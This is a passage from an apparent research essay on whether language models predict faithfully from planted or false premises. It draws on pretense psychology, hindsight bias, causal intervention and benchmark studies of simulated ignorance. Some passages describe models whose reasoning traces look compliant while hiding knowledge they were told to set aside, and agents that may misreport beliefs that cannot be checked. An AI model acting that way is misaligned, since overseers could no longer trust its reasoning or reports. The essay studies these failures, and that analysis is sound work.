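A researcher who plants a newspaper page about the loss of the Panama Canal can choose between the two principles more easily than a literary critic can. The researcher wants the reality principle, because freight rates would depend on ships, fuel and distances, whatever people in 2010 expected. But people wrote most of the text that models learn from, and when they write about imaginary disasters, they describe what they think would happen. If they all share a mistake about shipping, as Doyle's readers did about snakes, a model that continues invented texts will probably repeat it. The model's continuations therefore tend to follow something like the mutual belief principle, which is one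 reason they can differ from what would happen in the counterfactual world.

A text can also be false within its own fiction. Lewis's *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (1983) discusses a song in which a stockman called Ugly Dave boasts of his skills and claims to be "duke of every blasted thing". The singer is pretending to be a man telling lies, so the claim is false even within the song. The "full solution" to alignment that GPT-3.5 outlined may have been the same kind of boast.

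Premises can also contradict themselves. Watson's old war wound is in his shoulder in one Holmes story and in his leg in another. By the usual rules of logic, anything follows from a contradiction, yet readers still follow the stories without trouble. Lewis argues that they divide the stories into consistent parts and reason within each one. It's true in the stories that the wound is in his shoulder, and true that it's in his leg, but not true that he has two wounds. A planted page with carelessly mismatched dates should be treated the same way, since someone who notices the mismatch can still work out what would follow from the rest.

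### The tea party

These rules are meant to describe the right answers. They don't explain how people, including two-year-olds, reach those answers while believing that the premise is false.

In an experiment by the psychologist Alan Leslie, a child "fills" two toy cups with pretend juice or tea. The experimenter turns one cup upside down, shakes it and puts it back. The child then has to point to the full cup and the empty cup. Two-year-olds point to the one that was turned over as the empty cup, even though both cups have been empty the whole time.

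Leslie (1987), in *Pretense and Representation*, asks why pretending doesn't damage what a child knows. If a child pretended that a banana was a telephone and stored that thought with everything else she had learned, she would end up with strange ideas about telephones, which would get worse the more she played. Leslie proposes that the mind copies its representation of the situation and puts the copy in something like quotation marks, which cut it off from its usual effects. He calls this decoupling. Ordinary rules of inference still work inside the quotation marks, but their conclusions stay inside too. If the cup "contains tea" and the child tips it over, she infers that the table is "wet" but doesn't expect to find real tea on it.

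Leslie also distinguishes pretending from making a mistake. Someone who jumps up because they mistakenly think they see a spider on the table acts as if a spider were there, but they aren't pretending. A pretender perceives the real situation correctly while pretending. So in people, recognizing that the premise is false is part of pretending.

Nichols and Stich, in *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense* (2000), describe the machinery in more detail. In the tea party, it would work roughly like this:

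1. The premise that this is a tea party goes into a workspace called the Possible World Box, which is separate from the child's beliefs.
2. The child's beliefs about cups, liquids and gravity become available there as well.
3. A mechanism called the UpDater removes or changes any belief that conflicts with the premise, such as the belief that both cups are empty. People already use this mechanism to revise their beliefs when they learn something new.
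4. Ordinary inference works on whatever is left. When the experimenter tips one cup over, the child infers that it is now empty.
5. The child comes to believe a conditional, that if this were a tea party, that cup would be empty.

A researcher who plants an observation wants an answer like the conditional in the last step, which the child can believe without believing the premise.

Nichols and Stich also asked ten college students to act out scenes, such as ordering in a fast-food restaurant or hearing a noise in the basement while home alone. One "cashier" charged $4.85 for an imaginary hamburger, took a pretend twenty and used real arithmetic to work out the $15.15 in change. When asked, the students all said they had never become confused and thought they were really in a restaurant. In the basement scene, one student picked up a real telephone and dialed 911, but made sure the call didn't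 go through. She was working out what she would do about a burglar while acting on the knowledge that there wasn't one.

Ten students acting out scenes on camera don't prove that a Possible World Box exists, and Nichols and Stich expect some of their guesses to be wrong. They also disagree with Leslie about whether a young child needs to understand what pretending is in order to pretend. But whoever is right about the mechanism, the tea party shows that a mind can know a premise is false and still draw the right conclusion from it. Anyone who thinks that recognizing a scenario as fictional must stop a language model from predicting accurately within it therefore needs a reason specific to language models.

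### From a toy cup to the Panama Canal

The child at the tea party has to set aside one belief and make one inference. The planted newspaper page requires far more of both. A faithful predictor has to set aside its knowledge that ships passed through the canal in 2014, which is easy because it plainly contradicts the premise. It also has to reconsider the ships that owners were ordering to fit the wider locks Panama was then building. An order for a ship 49 meters wide has no obvious connection to an earthquake, but without the canal the owner might well have chosen a different size. The predictor still has to keep the distance from Shanghai to New York, the capacity of American railways and the existence of the Suez Canal, because it needs such facts to work out what follows from the premise.

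Nichols and Stich say they have no idea how the UpDater decides what to change. Cognitive scientists call this the frame problem, and nobody had solved it. Nichols and Stich argue only that people must have some mechanism for it, since they revise their beliefs quickly and fairly well every day. This is a good reason to think that people can do it in pretense too. It's a weaker reason to expect them to predict five years of world trade accurately in a counterfactual world, because they can't check each guess against the news as they normally would.

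Premises also leave a lot undecided. Pretenders fill in these details with what Nichols and Stich call a Script Elaborator, and they don't always choose what is likely. In one restaurant scene, a woman turned down the wine list and asked for her pasta without pepper because she was allergic. She said afterward that she really would turn down a wine list, to avoid having to prove her age, but had made up the allergy. A reader couldn't tell from the transcript which detail was invented. Another student played a rude customer "Because playing is more fun," though he said he would never behave that way. In a third scene, the waiter brought a two-handed sword to cut the lamb chops and accidentally beheaded one of the diners.

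A model that writes a whole trade-journal article must also fill in details that don't follow from the loss of the canal, such as a shipping company's name, a quotation and a price. It can make these up and still be faithful if such details turn up about as often as they would in the counterfactual world. The woman's refusal of the wine list would meet this standard, but the sword wouldn't.

### Choosing what is interesting

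Novelists often invent things that their premise doesn't make likely. They have good reason to follow the premise to some extent, since readers complain if a character crosses the Atlantic in an afternoon in 1850. But they also need something dramatic to happen. A novel about a destroyed canal will probably contain a ruined shipping family or a war, and it's unlikely to be about containers moving to Los Angeles at a slightly higher cost. Each event may follow plausibly from the one before, even though the whole sequence is very improbable.

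Some conventions go further and supply facts of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a zombie story that never describes how zombies move. It's true in this story that they don't run, because zombies stumble in traditional zombie stories. Neither of Walton's principles explains this very well, since real biology doesn't settle how zombies would move and most people have no settled view about it outside the stories. Relying on genre conventions helps a reader get the zombies right, but it would cause errors in a forecast. For example, someone who has read many disaster novels might expect the official who ignored the warnings to be the first to die.

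Language models are trained on many novels. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) cites a count by Alex Reisner in which about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction. The paper also compares two versions of BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words: one trained on Wikipedia alone and one on Wikipedia and novels. In its analysis, the novels contributed most to the model's ability to produce plausible people who don't exist.

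Training on a library that is one-third fiction probably both helps and hurts. The model gets a lot of practice carrying false premises forward, which it has to do to predict the next page of a novel, but it gets just as much practice predicting coincidences and last-minute rescues. Roland and So didn't test whether either version of BERT could follow a premise accurately, so we can't tell from their results which effect is larger.

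Lewis is more hopeful about what fiction can teach. He suggests that people often have plenty of evidence for something but have never put it together. A story in which it is obviously true can lead them to ask whether it's true in life, and sometimes they can answer at once. But he says fiction can't replace evidence, and warns that it can spread errors if the author is mistaken or readers already have misleading evidence. If Lewis is right, imagining a world without the canal could bring out consequences of what a model has already learned about shipping.

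### Premises that people won't accept

Sometimes the simulation never starts. Nichols and Stich quote a transcript of two four-year-olds, Val and Abe, at play. Val proposes pretending that a monster is coming, and Abe refuses because it's too scary.

Adult readers also refuse some premises. They accept dragons and time travel, but balk when a narrator states that a mother was right to kill her baby because it was a girl. In *The Puzzle of Imaginative Resistance* (2000), Tamar Szabó Gendler argues that readers are mainly unwilling to imagine this, because they suspect that the author wants them to adopt the moral view in real life as well. She rejects the explanation that they can't imagine it because it's impossible, like a square circle. Her counterexample is a story in which twelve stops being the sum of two primes, which is also impossible, but which readers follow without much trouble.

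This limit on prediction is fairly narrow and doesn't affect a page about a canal. Even with a repugnant premise, a forecaster usually needs to know only what people who held the view would do, and historians regularly work that out without holding it themselves.

### Forgetting on request

Hindsight is a bigger problem. In the tea party, the child has to reason from something she doesn't believe. A predictor often also has to reason as if it didn't know something it does know, and people are bad at this.

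Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975, describes the classic experiments. In the first, students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and then estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes. Some read only the passage. The others, in four groups, also read a sentence reporting one of the outcomes as what had really happened. The report was false for three of the four groups.

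Students who read no outcome gave a British victory a 33.8 percent chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2 percent. Reading that the Gurkhas won, which never happened, raised students' average estimate for that outcome from 21.3 to 38.4 percent. Across six versions of the experiment, people gave the reported outcome a higher probability in all 24 comparisons.

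In the second experiment, 80 students read passages with an outcome attached, and Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they hadn't known the outcome. In the third, students guessed the answers of other students who didn't know it. If people could set the outcome aside, the rise should have disappeared in both experiments.

| What the students had to do | Average rise in the reported outcome's probability |
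|---|---|
| Judge how likely each outcome was | 10.8 points |
| Answer as if they didn't know the outcome | 9.2 points |
| Guess the answers of students who didn't know it | 8.7 points |

The instructions to ignore the outcome reduced its effect only slightly, and neither reduction was statistically significant. In the second experiment, however, the Gurkha passage showed almost no effect for a British victory (29.8 percent against 29.4), which Fischhoff attributed to sampling error.

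Later replications of Fischhoff's study have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a clear effect, averaging about 0.6 of a standard deviation. The study's replication record also lists two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The large sample makes the 2021 result hard to dismiss, but the bias may not appear in every group of people or with every passage.

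People may manage the tea party and fail at this partly because knowing an outcome changes what the other facts seem to mean. Fischhoff also asked students to rate how relevant each fact in the passage was, on a seven-point scale. Students who were given no outcome rated the fact that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 4.28, while those who had read of a British victory rated it at 5.78. In the second experiment, students who were supposed to ignore the British victory still believed that they would have seen the importance of this fact without knowing the outcome.

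The UpDater, as Nichols and Stich describe it, removes beliefs that conflict with a premise. "The officers learned caution" doesn't conflict with the premise, so it stays, along with the extra weight hindsight has given it. Removing the outcome doesn't undo its effects on other beliefs. Leakage could survive in the same way in a predictor that never states a forbidden fact. An article from a 2015 without the canal might never mention real ships in the canal and still treat some small company as important, because in our world that company later became large.

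Knowing the outcome biased the students' predictions by nine or ten points but didn't fully determine them. Most students who had read that the Gurkhas won still treated a British victory as possible, and only 2.1 percent of those given an outcome in the first experiment called it certain. The equivalent bias in language models could be smaller or much larger, because Fischhoff's students had read one sentence about the outcome, while a model may have been trained on millions about the years it is supposed to disregard.

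### An invitation to pretend

Another difference is that people who pretend know from the start that they are pretending. Lewis, drawing on Walton, describes fiction as a cooperative game, with rules known to both sides, in which storytellers pretend to pass on information and their audience pretends to learn it. Nichols and Stich argue that pretenders act as they do because they really want to behave roughly as they would if the premise were true. The students knew they were supposed to act as though they were in a restaurant, and Abe understood the monster game well enough to refuse to play.

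A pure predictor has no such desire. If it reasons from a false premise, it does so because training led it to continue certain kinds of text that way. Experiments on children can't show whether its internal workings include anything like a Possible World Box. A researcher who disguises an invented newspaper page as a real one also doesn't invite the model to pretend. An instruction such as "Suppose that an earthquake had destroyed the Panama Canal in 2010" would make the task plain, but without one the model has to infer from the page alone which world it should be predicting.

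## Which world a planted observation describes

A faithful prediction matches what would follow if the premise were true. But a premise can become true in more than one way, and each way may have different consequences.

### The barometer

Suppose the air pressure over a town is low on one day in three. It rains on 80 percent of those days and on 5 percent of the others, so the overall chance of rain is 0.8 × 1/3 + 0.05 × 2/3 = 0.3. The town hall barometer measures the pressure accurately, so anyone who sees a low reading should expect rain with probability 0.8. One day a child opens the case and pushes the needle down without looking outside. The reading is just as low, but the probability of rain is still 0.3, because pushing the needle doesn't change the air pressure.

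The computer scientist Judea Pearl marks this difference with a "do-operator":

P(rain | low reading) = 0.8

P(rain | do(low reading)) = 0.3

The upper line is ordinary conditioning, which treats the reading as evidence about its causes. In the lower line, "do" means that somebody set the reading from outside, so we remove its usual causes and leave the rest of the world as it was. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) explains that such an intervention can affect only what lies downstream of it. The child's prank may make people carry umbrellas, but it can't change the air pressure.

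Philosophers face a similar choice when they ask what would have happened if some event had gone differently. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) describes it for a deterministic world, where the laws of nature and the starting conditions fix everything that happens. Most philosophers have followed David Lewis and imagined a "small miracle", which breaks the laws just enough to produce the event without changing what came before it. Others keep the laws and suppose that the background conditions were slightly different. An earthquake in Panama, for example, could come from a miracle or from a fault that had been under strain for centuries. The difference hardly matters when predicting freight rates, but it matters a lot when predicting whether Costa Rica will have an earthquake next.

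Someone who knows that a child forced the needle to a low reading can get the same 0.3 by ordinary conditioning, without the do-operator, provided the child didn't choose the moment by looking at the sky. A person who is 95 percent sure of the prank should answer 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.325, the same kind of blend as for a planted page. The suspicion improves a prediction of what happens after children push needles, but it distorts an estimate of what low readings normally mean.

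### A brilliant paper and the field behind it

The planted observation could be a brilliant research paper instead of a needle. In this example, the model starts with a 2 percent probability that the field is far more advanced than it seems. Half of all papers are brilliant in an advanced field, compared with 1 in 100 in an ordinary one. If the model treats the paper as evidence about the field, the probability of an advanced field rises to about 51 percent, and the next paper has a 26 percent chance of being brilliant. If somebody inserted the paper, it isn't evidence about the field, so the probability of an advanced field stays at 2 percent, and the next paper has about a 2 percent chance of being brilliant.

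A second brilliant paper raises the answer to 49 percent if the model treats the papers as evidence. If it treats them as inserted, the answer stays at 2 percent, even after a hundred more. So adding observations to a prompt, as Hubinger and colleagues recommend, helps only if the model takes them as evidence.

Hubinger and colleagues hope for the evidential answer. They suggest in a footnote that a model shown unusually good present-day alignment research might infer a world where the field is further along, and predict that world. Someone who plants a textbook from the year 4000 wants the same kind of inference, because the book is valuable for the two thousand years of work that would have led to it.

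A model that takes the planting into account may instead predict an ordinary world with one odd document in it. Readers ask who wrote the textbook, a few experts check the proofs, and the next textbook is no better than usual. Unlike a continuation of a parody or a prompt, this could be an accurate forecast of what would happen if such a book turned up today. It would then be a faithful prediction, but of a world the user didn't ask about. Likewise, if someone slipped the page about the Panama Canal into a real newspaper in 2010, ships would still sail through the canal the next morning and the newspaper would print a correction. Even a model that generalizes as Hubinger and colleagues hope, by predicting what its "cameras" would show, still has to infer how the page got in front of them.

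Sometimes the user wants the interventional answer. Hubinger and colleagues mention conditioning a model on a researcher starting a project, then asking the model for an observation from a year later. Researchers tend to start projects when they have money and a promising idea, so a model that takes the start as evidence will infer both. That inference makes the forecast too optimistic for a laboratory director who wants to know what would happen if she assigned the project to somebody.

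### Simulated shoppers

Marketing researchers have run into this problem in a setting where they could compare the model's answers with people's. Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, chose 40 grocery products and gave each one 11 prices, from zero to twice its regular price at Walmart. They surveyed 1,000 Americans, nine of whom they excluded, and asked each person about all 40 products at randomly chosen prices. They also told GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to play a customer who sees a product at a given price, and collected 50 answers for each combination of product and price.

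People were less willing to buy as prices rose, but the simulated customers' demand curve was an inverted U because they also bought less when prices were very low. The shape remained when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero. In an earlier step, they had asked the model to fill in other details of the scene. At higher prices, it filled in higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a competing brand, and a later expiration date.

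These associations make sense in ordinary data. Expensive milk is often sold in expensive shops, where other brands cost more too, and very cheap milk may be about to go bad. But the survey drew its prices at random, and a random draw can't change what a customer paid last week. The survey therefore measured P(purchase | do(price)), while the model's answers looked more like P(purchase | price).

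Kong, Jin and Zhang repeated the task with GPT-4o in *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) and got the inverted U again. In its reasoning traces, the model interpreted a price of zero as a pricing error. This is a sensible guess about a real shop, but in the experiment the researchers had set the price to zero.

The usual statistical remedy is to hold the other variables fixed. Giving the simulated customers ages, incomes and other demographics improved the curve but didn't fix it. When Gui and Toubia also set the price of a rival to Coca-Cola at $8.26, the customers always bought Coke at or below that price and never above it. Real shoppers often don't know the rival's price, but the prompt had made it hard to ignore. In a comparison with another group of people, the average error in purchase probability was 0.225 with 14 demographic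 details. Adding a score for how freely each person spends money reduced the error to 0.097, but it rose to 0.193 as the list grew to 30 items.

Telling the model about the experiment worked more consistently. In the new prompt, Gui and Toubia told the model that the price was drawn at random from a stated range, and that the customer saw only one price and didn't know about the draw. This reduced the error by between 1 percent and more than 60 percent in every OpenAI model they tested, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4.1.

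They also trained GPT-4o-mini further on the human answers for three groups of products and tested it on a fourth, with and without the explanation at each stage. In some runs they mixed in Amazon records that contained purchases but no decisions not to buy. The table gives the average errors.

| Further training of GPT-4o-mini | No explanation at test | Explanation at test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.532 | 0.397 |
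| Survey, without explanation | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Survey, with explanation | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Survey and Amazon, without explanation | 0.233 | 0.126 |
| Survey and Amazon, with explanation | 0.145 | 0.120 |

In the fourth row, the Amazon records made the model much worse, but explaining the experiment at test time removed nearly half of the error without more training. The model seems to have already learned how people respond to random prices, but it needed to be told that the question was about random prices.

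The explanation helped the model without further training much less than one might hope. Its average error fell from 0.532, which is worse than always guessing 50 percent (an error of at most 0.5), to 0.397, which is still poor. Some of the improvement may come from a change of role, because the old prompt told the model to be a customer and the new one told it to be an expert who predicts customers' behavior. Kong and colleagues also found that describing the design was enough for this task, but that two more complicated economic games also required guidance on how to reason.

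#### Asking about the past

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, looked for the same problem in six models from three developers. In one test, simulated Americans read a sentence that favored either strict border enforcement or immigration reform. The researchers then asked about things the sentence shouldn't affect, such as race, citizenship and party. If the answers depend on which sentence came before, the model has inferred a different person from that sentence. Taken together, the answers shifted substantially, which Lin and colleagues describe as working "against the arrow of time".

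They think better models may be more prone to this because they are better at inferring causes from what they read. In a test with film recommendations, the two smallest and oldest models did drift the least. But one of them, Gemma-3-4B, drifted the most in the survey, so the pattern is unclear.

The same method could show how a model treats a planted paper. A researcher could ask the model how many people worked in the field five years before the paper appeared. If the estimate rises with the paper's quality, the model is treating the paper as evidence of an advanced field. If the estimate doesn't change, the model may be treating the paper as an insertion or ignoring it. To tell which, the researcher would also need to ask about something the paper should affect even if it was inserted.

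### What carries over to planted documents

The shopping experiment clearly shows that knowing something is artificial can improve a prediction. Gui and Toubia wanted to predict what happens when someone sets a price, and the model was told that someone had set it. But telling a model that someone made up a textbook could make its predictions worse, by steering it away from the advanced world and toward the ordinary one.

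It is more useful to tell the model which question to answer. Gui and Toubia call a way of writing prompts ambiguous if it turns two questions with different correct answers into the same prompt. No model can then answer both correctly, however capable it is, because it receives the same input each time. Planted documents can have this problem. A bare newspaper page could stand for "What follows if this page is true?" or "What follows if someone slips this page into the newspaper?" Training could remove the ambiguity in practice by establishing a convention that such pages always stand for one of the two questions.

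Without such a convention, a researcher could write: "We made up this page. Predict what would have happened if the newspaper had printed it because it was true." This admits the invention and still asks for the evidential answer. The shopping results make it plausible that this explanation would help an assistant, but they don't test that. The model also had much more information about groceries than it could have about the year 4000. A base model is harder to instruct because it treats the explanation as more text to continue, which makes the explanation another observation conditional.

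Disclosure can also introduce errors. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, several actors give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, and about 37 percent of the real participants' answers follow the group. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, ran a version with language models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt described a routine task. When the prompt named the Asch experiment, it followed the group 83.3 percent of the time, sometimes after stating the correct answer. Two Llama models hardly changed. gpt-oss-120B may have acted out the famous result or taken the name as an instruction to conform, and Bose leaves both possibilities open. In either case, naming the experiment made the model's answers less like people's. Gui and Toubia described how they chose the prices without naming a well-known study, which is probably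 safer.

### Stating the premise instead

A predictor given a document always has to account for how the document came to exist. A researcher could avoid this by stating the premise as a fact, which Scientist AI, a design by Bengio and colleagues, would allow. Suppose Scientist AI's data include a record that the Flat Earth Society said the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. When the predictor explains the record, it must also estimate the probability that the claim is true. This estimate should be tiny, because the claim fits badly with everything else in the data.

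An earlier paper on the design, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), explains why predicting the text isn't enough, using the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" as an example. A model can become very good at predicting who will write this sentence and when, without estimating whether it is true.

If the premise is stated directly, the predictor no longer has to ask who wrote the page, but it must still treat the premise as either evidence or an intervention. If it conditions on the fact that the canal collapsed in 2010, it should infer a cause, perhaps an earthquake that also damaged Panama City. If it treats the collapse as an intervention, the canal is gone but the city is undamaged. Bengio and colleagues require the predictor to treat its own published forecasts as interventions, using the do-operator. A published forecast that a bank will fail could start a run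 on the bank, so it should change the predictor's estimates about the future, but not about the past, because publishing it can't have weakened the bank last year. They suggest teaching this with examples in do-notation, which might also work for stated premises like the canal's collapse.

A premise that contradicts the training data creates a more awkward problem, because the predictor estimates what is probable given both. Suppose the premise is that the canal collapsed in 2010, but the dataset is full of reports of ships using it after that year. The reports then need an explanation. Perhaps engineers rebuilt the canal very quickly, or perhaps many people lied. This is the right way to reason about our own world after astonishing news, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know about a world without the canal. And if the dataset lists even one later passage as a directly measured fact,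 the premise may have probability zero, which would leave the conditional probability undefined.

The formal models in *Backtracking Counterfactuals* avoid this by representing the actual and counterfactual worlds separately. A ship's log from 2014 belongs to the actual world, but it can still provide evidence about conditions the two worlds share, such as how much cargo Shanghai had to send. It doesn't imply that a ship used a canal that no longer exists in the counterfactual world. To answer the question about freight rates, a Scientist AI would need either a similar separation or a dataset that stops in 2010.

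The design also assumes that a predictor can learn what it means for a statement to be true in subjects where its data consist almost entirely of people's claims. Bengio and colleagues say developers would have to test this and other assumptions. For this one, they propose comparing the predictor's answers to pairs of questions, one about whether something is true and one about whether somebody said it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a related reason for caution, though its argument concerns agents that learn from rewards. Developers can reward true answers only where they can check them, and an agent trained this way may still misreport its beliefs where they can't, as with questions about a world without the Panama Canal.

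Today's assistants have no special notation for facts, so "Suppose the canal collapsed in 2010" is just text in a prompt. It is probably still better than a forged newspaper for most questions about shipping. Supposing helps much less with the textbook from the year 4000, because "suppose there is a correct textbook" gives the model none of the textbook's contents.

### When the model's own words become evidence

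A model's output becomes part of its input as it writes, so the model can also make the barometer mistake with its own text.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain this with a game. One box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records that don't include what the expert knew. The model correctly learns that a prize follows whichever box the expert opens. Then the model has to choose for itself. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks box 1 at random. If it now treats this choice as though the expert had made it, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1:

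P(prize | box 1) = 1

P(prize | do(box 1)) = 1/2

Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. They also simulated players choosing among five slot machines, one of which paid out on 75 percent of plays and the others on 25 percent. In three runs of 20 rounds, a player that treated its own past choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine twice, while one that treated them as interventions found the best machine all three times.

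Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) give a text example in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*. A model can't identify who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it was, so the model treats the name it has written as evidence that Maxwell is the author, and it repeats the mistake with more confidence in later sentences.

This needn't be an error if the model is only writing a sample document. Suppose it picks Maxwell exactly as often as Maxwell would turn out to be the author, and continues the text accordingly. The finished text is a fair sample of the documents that might exist, and many such samples would show how uncertain the author's identity is. The guess becomes a problem when a reader takes one sample as information about the author, or when something outside the model responds to it.

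This is a serious problem for the textbook from the year 4000, because its imagined author, like the expert with the boxes, knows things the model doesn't. The model may guess at a key step in a proof and then treat the step as sound, because an author from that time would have written it down only if it worked. The chapter would then report success with complete confidence. A proof checker could catch the mistake, but if nobody can formalize the argument, a reader would find the mistake much harder to catch.

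Douglas and colleagues describe a related failure with a card game. A player chooses a heart or a diamond in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any hand that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. Suppose the training data come from players who choose at random. Winning with three diamonds has probability 1/8, while starting with a heart and winning has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. So only a third of the winners started with a diamond, and a model that predicts what a winner would do opens with a heart two times out of three. It could have won every time by choosing three diamonds, but only a quarter of the players who started with a diamond chose two more. A prompt that asks for a successful research project may likewise produce a plan that usually succeeds for ordinary researchers, even if the model could carry out a better one.

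Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their results removes both problems in the limit. In the card game, the chance of opening with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5. They suggest this may partly explain why assistants improve when developers train them on their own outputs. Ortega and colleagues offer another solution, in which an expert who can see the hidden facts tells the model during training what the right choice would have been. Both solutions need either an environment that returns results or an expert who knows the answers, and researchers have neither for a world that exists only in a planted document.

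## Behavioral tests of prediction inside a false premise

Nobody can check a model's forecast of freight rates in a world without the Panama Canal, because there are no real rates to compare it with. A pretended date is easier to test, because forecasts can be compared with what actually happened. Researchers tell a model to answer as though it were January 2023 and it had learned nothing since, so the prompt makes plain that the premise is false. If the model predicts faithfully, its forecasts of later events should be about as good as those of a model that really doesn't know what happened. If they are better, the model has used knowledge of the actual world.

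### Pretending not to know

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, ran this test on nine models with yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. They scored each forecast with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (p − y)²

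Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

The nine models' training data ended at different times, from April 2024 to January 2025. About 200 of the questions had answers before April 2024, so every model had probably seen them. About 275 others got their answers after January 2025, so no model could have seen those. The models were told to use only information from before January 1, 2023, which is earlier than any of the answers.

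Without that instruction, the models did much better on the older questions. The instruction closed 48 percent of the gap. It worked best on business questions, where it closed 91 percent, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33 percent. Li and colleagues suspect that heavily reported events are harder for a model to set aside. If so, a planted page about a destroyed canal is a difficult case, since the canal's real history appears throughout the training data.

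The newer questions might simply have been harder, so Li and colleagues looked at how people did on them. Metaculus users' early forecasts scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, while the models averaged 0.11 and 0.24. (The models' figures are probably from runs without the pretended date, because the difference between them is about twice the gap that the instruction left.)

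They also compared models whose training data end at different times. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 has data up to September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2 has data up to about the end of that year, so only DeepSeek-V3.2 could have seen the answers to questions settled in the last three months of 2024. On those questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. On questions that neither could have seen, GPT-5.1 was slightly better. Each model's score also jumped where its own training data ended, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

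Someone actually forecasting in January 2023 would have to predict at most sixteen months ahead for the older questions and more than two years ahead for the newer ones, and should do worse on the newer ones for that reason alone. Some of the remaining 52 percent may therefore not be leakage. But distance grows gradually, so it can't explain these sudden jumps, which come at a different date for each model. There is real leakage, though its exact size is uncertain.

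Reading the models' reasoning traces wouldn't have revealed the leakage. When the prompt asked for written reasoning, more than 98 percent of the traces mentioned nothing from after the pretended date, according to a check by GPT-4o that mostly agreed with human checkers. One question was whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that such ceasefires are rare, mentioned a starting figure of 10 to 20 percent, and answered 4 percent. A good forecaster without hindsight might have said the same. Such leakage shows up only in the average over many questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) also warns that a trace with no sign of leakage can't rule it out, and its experiments use only models whose training data end before the questions begin.

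A few leaks were obvious. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100 percent chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023, citing approvals by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments that did not happen until that year.

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, leaked more than the others. The gap between newer and older questions averaged 0.086 for them and 0.064 for the rest, or 0.097 and 0.067 when the prompt asked for written reasoning. Li and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning rewards both correct answers and reasoning that looks compliant, so a model that already has the answer learns to justify it with compliant-looking reasoning. They didn't test this explanation. Only three of the nine models were reasoning models, so the difference might not hold in a larger group.

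### Switching an answer on request

An earlier study seems to show the opposite about reasoning. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models to pretend it was an earlier date and gave them nearly 1,700 questions of three kinds. Some asked about facts that had changed, such as who is president of the United States. Others asked for the meaning of a word like "TikTok", which meant the ticking of a clock before it meant a video app. The rest asked about consequences of an event the model was supposed not to know about, such as the year Tokyo held the Olympics. Someone in 2018 would say 2020, because the pandemic that delayed the games until 2021 hadn't happened yet.

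On average, three ordinary models succeeded on about 82.5 percent of the facts and 70 percent of the word meanings, but only 19.2 percent of the consequences. They could usually withhold a fact when the question asked for it directly, but they mostly failed to withhold its effects. Reasoning models did far better on consequences, as the success rates with one of the two instructions show:

| Model | Facts | Word meanings | Consequences |
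|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84% | 67% | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 (reasoning) | 90% | 57% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82% | 58% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 75% | 14% |

DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the three reasoning models that Li and colleagues tested, so a difference in models can't be the whole explanation. The main reason is that the two studies score knowledge of the real outcome in opposite ways. Gao and colleagues chose events that turned out differently from what people expected, and offered two answers, the real one and the one that fits the pretended date. A model that uses its knowledge of the real outcome therefore gets the question wrong, whereas on a Metaculus question the same knowledge improves its score.

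A model can also pass the two-answer test without ignoring what it knows about later events. If it knows that the Olympics took place in 2021 and sees 2020 and 2021 as the options, it can infer that 2020 is the expected answer for the pretended date. Another question in the set asks, from the standpoint of 2010, which country hosted the 2015 Africa Cup of Nations. Equatorial Guinea did, but the answer counted as correct is Morocco, the original host. African football's governing body didn't choose Morocco until January 2011, so in 2010 this answer could only have been a guess. A model that reliably gives it is working backward from what it knows about later years.

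This is still a real ability, close to what a novelist does. The model has to find the event that the premise rules out and work out what would have happened without it. That is easiest when there is only one such event and the options point to it. A probability forecast is different because everything the model has read about the war in Ukraine may shift its estimate slightly, and no single step of its reasoning contains the mistake. So reasoning probably helps a model exclude a particular fact much more than it helps correct a general bias in its estimates. The students in Fischhoff's hindsight experiments had similar trouble.

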